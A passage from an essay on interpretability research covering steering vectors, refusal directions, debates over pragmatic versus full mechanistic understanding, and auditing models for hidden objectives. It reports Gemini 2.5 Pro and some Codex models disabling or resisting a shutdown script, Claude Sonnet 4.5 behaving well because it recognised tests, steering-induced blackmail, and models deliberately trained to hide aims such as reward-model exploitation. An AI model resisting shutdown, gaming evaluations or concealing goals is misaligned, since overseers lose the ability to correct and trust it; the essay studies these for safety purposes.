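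In the $Q_8$ task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But its change was more than twice as large as the register edit's, pointed about 75 degrees away from it, and was mostly outside the register. The function vector therefore does not write to the register directly, though later layers might still convert its change into a change in the register.

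The main comparison used two ordinary language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. If steering recreates the state that a correct prompt would produce, copying that state from the correct run should also work, and the steering vector should be effective when it is no larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

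For reference, the researchers copied the final token's activations from the correct run at the chosen layer and every later one. This gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They measured how much it increased the right answer's lead over an alternative, in log probability, and expressed the other effects as a percentage of that increase:

| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
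|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking them to the natural length removed nearly all of their effect. Copying in the correct activation at only one layer also had almost no effect. So the function vectors did not work by recreating the activation that a correct prompt produces at that layer.

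In Llama, the effect at least depended on using the right vector, but in Qwen a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the past-tense one. The name "past-tense vector" would therefore be misleading in Qwen, even though the vector does make the model produce past tenses.

The researchers also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The steering effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. This suggests that the model did not quickly convert the vector into a task state of its own, because the effect should then have survived an earlier subtraction. In another experiment, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels. When the researchers switched the labels, the effect of steering did not switch with them, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

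These results leave open whether the vectors resemble something the model computes elsewhere. The vectors came from attention heads in layer 13 or later, but the researchers added them after layers 7 and 8, where we would expect the natural activation to lack information that later heads have yet to collect. The task information might also be at other tokens, which the experiment left unchanged. Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, which they chose because steering worked well there, so the experiment doesn't show how often steering relies on such large changes.

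### Can different vectors have the same effect?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For small changes, the effect of a vector on the output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

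$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ point in different directions but change the output equally. If one such $v_0$ exists, infinitely many do, because adding any multiple of it to $v$ also leaves the effect on the output unchanged.

The algebra is sound, but $J$ depends on the prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, so the argument does not guarantee that two vectors are equivalent on every prompt. The practical question is how much real steering vectors can differ without changing the result.

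The researchers steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and positive sentiment, and used classifiers to score the text. They compared each steering vector with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it. On average, the scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and the researchers treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors that follow the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, which the researchers describe as nearly opposite, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

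These comparisons are informative only if steering changed the trait. Suppose the text scores 0.60 for positive sentiment without steering, 0.61 with one vector and 0.60 with another. The steered scores are similar because neither vector has much effect. If the unsteered score were 0.30, the same two results would mean that both vectors had roughly doubled it. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores at several steering strengths, including zero, and report that steering reliably shifts behaviour. But their difference measure compares only the steered outputs with each other, so a small value could mean that both vectors work or that neither does.

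The unsteered score matters most for the two vectors that point in partly opposite directions. Suppose the vectors are equally long and their effects add up. The second vector contains −0.54 times the first, so if the first raises sentiment by $x$ above the unsteered score, that component should lower it by $0.54x$. The rest of the second vector would have to raise sentiment by $1.54x$ for the two vectors to have the same effect. This could happen, but if $x$ is close to zero, neither vector has much effect to explain. The second method also leaves the vector's sign arbitrary, so there was no reason to expect that adding it would make the text more positive.

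A further experiment includes an unsteered baseline, but for next-token scores rather than for the traits. For formality, adding the steering vector moved Qwen's next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and then adding an equally long vector at right angles to it moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the second move was larger than the first (118.2 against 113.1). The extra vectors clearly changed the next-token scores, even if the classifiers detected little difference in the text.

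Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the extra vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. But replacing a vector both removes the old effect and adds a new one. If these two effects are equally large and unrelated, then by Pythagoras's theorem either change alone will be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, times as large as both together. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73, as one would expect if the extra vector had as much effect as the steering vector itself.

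Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate how much of the activation space has no effect on the output by counting the directions along which natural activations barely vary. But a direction with little natural variation can still affect the output, as the dormant unit in Makelov, Lange and Nanda's small network does. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the two kinds of direction are the same.

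The refusal experiments are better evidence that steering vectors are not unique, because the models' behaviour without steering is clear. The models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, and several quite different directions change this behaviour.

### Reading a variable, or finding a fact, without controlling it

The opposite problem arises when a probe can detect a variable but steering along the probe's direction has no useful effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied an effect from behavioural economics in which people tend to take more risks after a loss that is still only on paper than after one they have settled. They built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was on paper or settled. At layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, this direction also separated the two cases in new prompts.

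They then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the steering strength. Steering towards "on paper" should have lowered the average wager, but it raised it by about 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case.

The model may represent whether a loss is settled without using this information to choose a wager, in which case even a perfect steering vector should not change the wager. But the wagers might also have stayed the same because the steering direction was wrong or the method failed for some other reason. To test the vector, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper. It answered "settled" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% with strong steering in one direction, and 12.0% with strong steering in the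 other. Because the vector barely changed even these answers, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The model was also right only about half the time without steering, and a software fault repeated the instructions in some of these prompts.

A similar gap exists between finding where a model stores a fact and changing it. Causal tracing intervenes on a model's activations to find the components that affect its recall of a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. ROME and other editing methods use the results to decide which weights to change. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit. They could often change a fact by editing a layer that tracing had not picked out.

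Causal tracing shows where restoring information brings back a model's old answer. An edit only has to produce a new answer, and it can do so in a later layer by overriding a fact that an earlier layer retrieved. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the researchers made the change. Barez and colleagues similarly treat localisation as a starting point, because a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

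### Applying stricter tests to the refusal direction

Researchers can test specificity by comparing a vector with others of the same length, as in the function vector experiments, and by checking what else the vector changes. Wollschläger and colleagues measured how removing a refusal direction affected TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing a direction they had trained to have fewer side effects lowered it only to 51.4. The first direction therefore seems to affect more than refusal, and some of its side effects are avoidable.

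The size of the refusal vector is easier to justify than that of the function vectors. Arditi and colleagues added the unscaled difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, so at the layer and token where they measured it, the harmless average moves to the harmful one. But they also added the vector at every other token, where the natural difference might be smaller or point in a different direction.

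Evidence on transfer is mixed. The vector worked on harmful requests from a dataset the researchers had not used to find it, but different kinds of refusal have different directions. Transfer can also fail after a small change in wording. Joshi and colleagues cite 2023 research in which models edited to change a fact went back to the original when someone paraphrased the question.

None of these tests shows that later layers use the vector as information about refusal or harm. For that, researchers need an equivalent of the move-swap control, in which the same edit should have different consequences depending on what the model has to do next. They could add the vector while a model reads a request for a cake recipe, and then either let it respond or ask it a question about the request:

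| What the vector carries | Response to the request | "Is this request harmful?" | "Is this request safe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | Refuses | Yes | No |
| A refusal is due | Refuses | No | Yes |
| A push towards negative words | Refuses | No | No |

All three vectors would pass an ordinary steering test, which measures only the response to the request. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a vector taken from the instruction should produce the first pattern, and a vector taken from the tokens after it should produce the second. Arditi and colleagues took theirs from the tokens after the instruction, so their vector should make the model refuse to write the recipe but still say that the request is safe.

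## If an explanation is useful, does it matter whether it is true?

A developer who only wants a chat model to refuse more often can use a steering vector without knowing whether it represents "this request is harmful" or "a refusal is due". The difference matters when the vector is used to detect harmful requests, because a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing could also prevent detection if the vector represents refusal, but not necessarily if it represents harmfulness.

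### What people want explanations for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists several uses for a better view inside models. It could reveal deception, block jailbreaks, limit the range of errors a model can make, and satisfy laws that require lenders to explain mortgage decisions. It could also help biologists learn from the patterns that models find in DNA and protein data. These uses place different demands on an explanation:

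| Purpose | What the explanation has to get right | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failures | What the model will do with inputs nobody has tried | The prediction holds in tests and fails in use |
| Debugging | Which change will fix a fault without causing others | The fix works only in the cases the engineer checked |
| Auditing for hidden aims | What the model would do if it expected nobody to notice | A model with a hidden aim passes the audit |
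| Scientific understanding | How the model works, or what it has learned about the world | Researchers build on a mechanism that does not exist |
| Justifying a decision | What led to this particular decision | The person affected contests the wrong thing |

Whether an explanation is true matters least in debugging, where an engineer can try the fix and see whether it works, and most when the explanation is used to justify a decision. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the bank tells her that her income was too low. She spends a year increasing her income, applies again and is turned down again. The explanation may have been useful to the bank, since it sounded reasonable and prevented a complaint, but it didn't help her get a loan.

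Predicting failures and auditing are harder to classify. In both, people want to know what a model will do in situations they can't test, so they can't just wait to see whether the explanation works.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

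One reason was disappointment with existing methods. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still left large errors, and when researchers ablated some components, others often compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Most methods also struggled with large models that write long chains of thought and use tools. Another reason was that models had become more interesting to study, since some now recognised tests or exploited flaws in how their training scored them. The team also thought that very powerful AI might arrive within two to five years, and wanted to do work that would be useful by then.

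They recommend that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a *proxy task* that measures progress towards it on today's models. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task could be to find an aim that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only if those fail.

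A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal predicts what will happen when researchers remove that direction, and their experiments test this prediction. The pragmatic position is therefore compatible with caring about truth. The DeepMind team objects to explanations supported only by other interpretability measures, such as an SAE's reconstruction error.

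They illustrate their approach with an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction took priority, it always complied.

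This result is useful to anyone writing instructions for Gemini, but it is weaker evidence about why the model resisted. A model that was reluctant to shut down but would obey a sufficiently explicit order would also have complied. The team mention a follow-up by the research group Palisade, in which some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Confusion about priorities is therefore unlikely to explain every case of resistance, although it may still explain Gemini's.

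### Steering a model that suspects a test

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and his colleagues subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite years of research on them.

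According to the DeepMind team, this example shows that partial understanding can be enough. Nobody knew in detail how Sonnet recognised tests, but the steering partly repaired an important safety check. The team classifies the steering as using a model's internals for control rather than understanding.

But the 8% is only useful if it is true that the vector removes the model's suspicion and does little else. In that case, the steered model's behaviour is a better guide to how the model acts with real users. If the vector also encourages misbehaviour, the steering may have created the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team point out this possibility themselves, though they doubt it explains the result.

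The DeepMind team report that many vectors that stopped the model from saying it suspected a test did not lead it to blackmail anyone. A researcher who tried vectors until one produced blackmail might be selecting for vectors that cause blackmail. The team therefore advise choosing a vector for how well it suppresses awareness of the test, not for how much misbehaviour follows.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by applying the vector in conversations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. The vector should change little there if it only removes suspicion, but if it encourages misbehaviour directly, misbehaviour should increase there too. This would check whether the explanation of the 8% is true without requiring a complete account of how Sonnet works.

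### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a value here and there. Each printout gives a small clue, but together the clues can mislead. A debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, a mechanistic account could distinguish hypotheses that behaviour alone can't, such as that a model is cooperating and that it is only pretending to.

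His other argument is that advanced AI will probably look very different from today's models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working than people who found it by trial and error.

Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding by replacing a model's activations with the ones an explanation predicts, or by using causal scrubbing, and seeing how far the model's performance falls. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and others can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. He regards this as room for improvement, but it also shows how far away full understanding is.

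Gao cites progress from his own team, which trains new models with sparse circuits. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 uses 1,664 attention channels, 64 in each head. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data. These results show that a network can perform such tasks in a readable way, but not that GPT-2 does. Gao expects that the techniques could be extended to existing models.

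One commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is out of reach even for a single question. To be certain of an answer, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would require almost all of the model's detail. If they settle for an answer that is merely well supported, their work starts to resemble pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to future systems.

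Anthropic has combined the two goals. Lindsey and colleagues say they aim to reverse-engineer models to understand them and judge whether they are fit for purpose. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that reveals a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. Anthropic now says its early research mapped internal mechanisms and that it increasingly applies its methods to real models. Jack Lindsey's team, which did the steering on Sonnet, prefers to explore first and use an objective task mainly as a final check.

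### The case against the mechanistic programme

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the programme more completely in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that large models are complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce behaviour that is hard to trace to individual parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

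They also argue that researchers want something contradictory. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can only absorb an explanation of about a paragraph. If such a short explanation were possible, they suggest, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. Compression has to leave something out, and it is likely to leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often occur.

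The argument about size is weaker than it seems. The explanation of the network that adds on a circle left out most of the network's detail and still answered the researchers' question. A short explanation of why a chat model refuses one kind of request could be accurate even if no short explanation covers everything the model does. The worry about unusual cases is more serious. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous behaviour can't assume that the omitted details make no difference, because they may produce that behaviour.

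Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, in which researchers study and edit patterns of activity across many neurons, including the directions used for steering. The Sonnet result fits this recommendation because it relied on a direction rather than a circuit. But researchers who work with a direction still need to find out what it does.

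### Do features help with practical tasks?

SAEs provide the best-studied test of whether interpretable parts are useful. In 2025 the benchmark *AxBench* compared ways of making a model bring a concept into its answers. A model might have to include baseball while following some unrelated instruction, for instance. GPT-4o then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its fluency, for how well it followed the instruction, and for how naturally it included the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

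$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{fluency}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{concept}}}.$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. Steering with SAE features did worse than several simple alternatives, and asking for the concept in the prompt did best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. AxBench used feature labels written by language models and one steering strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took their labels from the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange. A feature that was active in many posts tagged "baseball" and in few others was labelled "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches among features that seemed able to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each. The SAEs then scored close to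 LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, but still did worse than prompting.

This suggests that more accurate labels can make features more useful, though the other changes may account for part of the gain. It doesn't show that an SAE has a good feature for any concept someone wants, because Jørgensen and Hansen only tested concepts for which they had already found a good match. They also propose that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label, but a steering effect alone doesn't show what a vector represents.

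AxBench tests control, so a poor score doesn't prove that the interpretation of a feature is false. A model might represent a concept in one place but use it only when several other conditions hold. The interpretation would then be accurate, but the feature would be hard to steer with. The success of prompting also shows that good control doesn't require an explanation of a model's internals.

In another test, the DeepMind team used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' messages. They had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary probe, because its parts had recognisable meanings. In March 2025 they reported that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline, and they reduced their work on the method. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared probes under four difficult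 conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a change between the training and test data. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

The DeepMind team still think SAEs are useful for finding things nobody was looking for. Two researchers they supervised were using SAEs to study why models make up facts, and came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made models give made-up answers instead of saying they didn't know, or say they didn't know the answers to easy questions. Many vectors could disrupt a model's answers like this, but the team found this result more convincing because the search that found the features didn't take into account whether the model would answer.

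### Finding behaviour that someone has hidden

Auditing comes closer to what many people hope interpretability will do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the aim, using SAEs among other methods. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

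The result shows that access helped, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from understanding the model. The DeepMind team note that the training data included obviously suspicious documents. Some of the successful approaches therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model that had acquired its aim less conspicuously.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used one of two methods to stop the model from confessing. A language model acting as investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.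 The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts that make the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Automated prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that supply the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

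The best tools used only the model's text. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. These tools made little difference for the corresponding models trained on conversations, and SAEs provided little benefit for any group.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the relevant output from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An explanation can therefore be true and still useless to the person or program that receives it.

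Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, raise a further doubt about such tests. A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to show some unwanted or odd behaviour so they can study it. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 of them from two small models with about a billion weights each. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. The team used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

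They then tried several interpretability tools, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Their average accuracy was 41.1% on models trained directly and 16.3% on models distilled from those, meaning trained on their outputs. Accuracy was 5.6% on the distilled models whose originals had learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

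The behaviours were equally strong, so the difference must come from something else that the training left behind. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the cause may be an unnatural style in the usual training data, which the distilled models don't pick up. A tool could then do well by detecting traces of that style. It should succeed on the usual test models whether it detects hidden behaviour or traces of artificial training. The two explanations predict different results on the distilled models, and on a real model whose bad behaviour emerged gradually during ordinary training.

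The experiments used small models and harmless behaviours, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems. Most of the better results also required comparing the model with one that lacked the behaviour, and auditors of a new model may have no suitable comparison.

### Useful falsehoods

Joshi and colleagues point out that pragmatism about explanations is much older than this debate, citing the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Angela Potochnik, among others. Van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a good theory has to be *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything it says about observable things is true. In his view, scientists can accept and use such a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things. He also held that what counts as a good explanation depends on the question and the context, so a theory's ability to explain something gives no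 extra reason to believe it.

Van Fraassen's criterion of empirical adequacy gives less support to loose standards than it might seem, because it covers everything observable, including future events and untested cases. A steering vector that worked on a hundred prompts would not meet this criterion if it failed on the next hundred. Researchers can also measure every activation in a network and the effect of any edit they make. The Clock algorithm fits the answers of Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention networks but not the networks' activations. Someone who followed van Fraassen and counted those measurements as observations would reject the Clock for those networks, as a realist would.

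In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Potochnik argues that science aims at understanding more than at truth. Scientists routinely use idealisations, assumptions they know to be false, because these help them see the causal patterns they care about. For example, physicists improve their account of a falling stone by ignoring air resistance when it makes little difference. An interpretability researcher who ignores small contributions from hundreds of neurons may be doing the same.

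But physicists know that they have ignored air resistance, and they know roughly when it will matter. A shopper who says she chose stockings for their quality, when their position influenced her choice, doesn't know what her explanation leaves out or when it will matter. Potochnik's argument therefore supports explanations that are false in known and limited ways, but it offers little support for rationalisations, because the people who rely on them don't know which part is false.

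Andrés Páez applies similar ideas to AI in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An explanation normally has to be true, but he thinks this condition is impossible to meet for many machine-learning models. He proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead, and accept simplified models that approximate the original well enough for a particular audience. A simplified model may be enough for a hospital manager who needs a rough idea of when a system is reliable, but it is less suitable for the loan applicant. As Rudin warned, an approximation that is right about most people may still give her the wrong reason.

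Maya Krishnan questions whether people need interpretability. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the term has no precise meaning and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. They could often pursue that aim directly. For instance, a regulator can check whether a lending model treats two groups differently by comparing its decisions and errors for each group, without examining the model's internals.

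Her argument works best when people can measure the outcome they care about. AuditBench gives it some support, since the best auditing tools used only text. The argument works less well for a model that recognises tests, because the outcomes researchers can measure may differ from the ones that matter. Sonnet's score of 0%, for example, accurately measured its behaviour in the tests, which may differ from its behaviour elsewhere.

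Emily Sullivan separates understanding a model from understanding the world through it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that how much we can learn from a model depends less on its complexity than on the evidence connecting it to the thing it is about. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a model that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. A model meant to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces has no comparable support.

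Conversely, a true explanation of a model is not enough for scientific discovery. A biologist might have a perfectly accurate account of how a model predicts a protein's behaviour, but the model might still be wrong about proteins.

### Can a pragmatist accept the demand for identification?

Responding to the DeepMind team's position, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the task. The evidence has to rule out other internal explanations that would lead to the same success on the proxy but to failure on the real goal, which they describe as a requirement for identifiability.

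Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can work without meeting this requirement. For example, concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Joshi and colleagues think such success may be enough for exploration, but not for uses where safety depends on the result. A grandmaster can try a new idea in a game and drop it if it fails, but someone who relies on a detector to catch a deceptive model may not find out that the detector has failed until the model has done harm.

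A pragmatist can accept this as a principle about proxies, and the DeepMind team already follow it to some extent. They tell researchers to keep asking how a proxy could differ from the real goal, and give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly states that it should lie. When they worry about what else the Sonnet vector contains, they are considering a rival explanation. Comparing trained and distilled models is also a way to rule out a rival explanation, and it requires no theory of identifiability.

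A pragmatist doesn't have to rule out all but one explanation. Suppose two accounts of a refusal direction differ on how many features it contains but predict the same refusals in every situation that matters. A developer who only wants to predict refusals has no reason to choose between them. If their predictions differ for a new kind of jailbreak, the developer does need to know which is right. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that different tasks need different degrees of identification.

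Their use of Kantamneni and colleagues' results is less convincing. They attribute the failure of SAE probes on changed data to a lack of identification, meaning that the training data did not determine which features should generalise. But ordinary probes have the same problem, and SAEs gave no consistent advantage over them. A lack of identification explains why a method might fail, but researchers still have to compare two unidentified methods to find out which does better.

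Formal guarantees also depend on assumptions about how concepts vary in the data. Joshi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because researchers then know what to check before they rely on a method. But the assumptions are hard to check for a concept such as deception in a future model, because nobody has reliable examples to compare.

In such cases a pragmatist and a realist may still disagree about what to do next. The DeepMind team usually prefer to wait until models show the behaviour and provide a better proxy. Gao would rather study mechanisms now, hoping that what researchers learn will still apply. Waiting could leave researchers too little time to develop a method once the behaviour appears, or they could miss the behaviour because the model hides it. But researchers who start now may spend years studying mechanisms that future models won't share.
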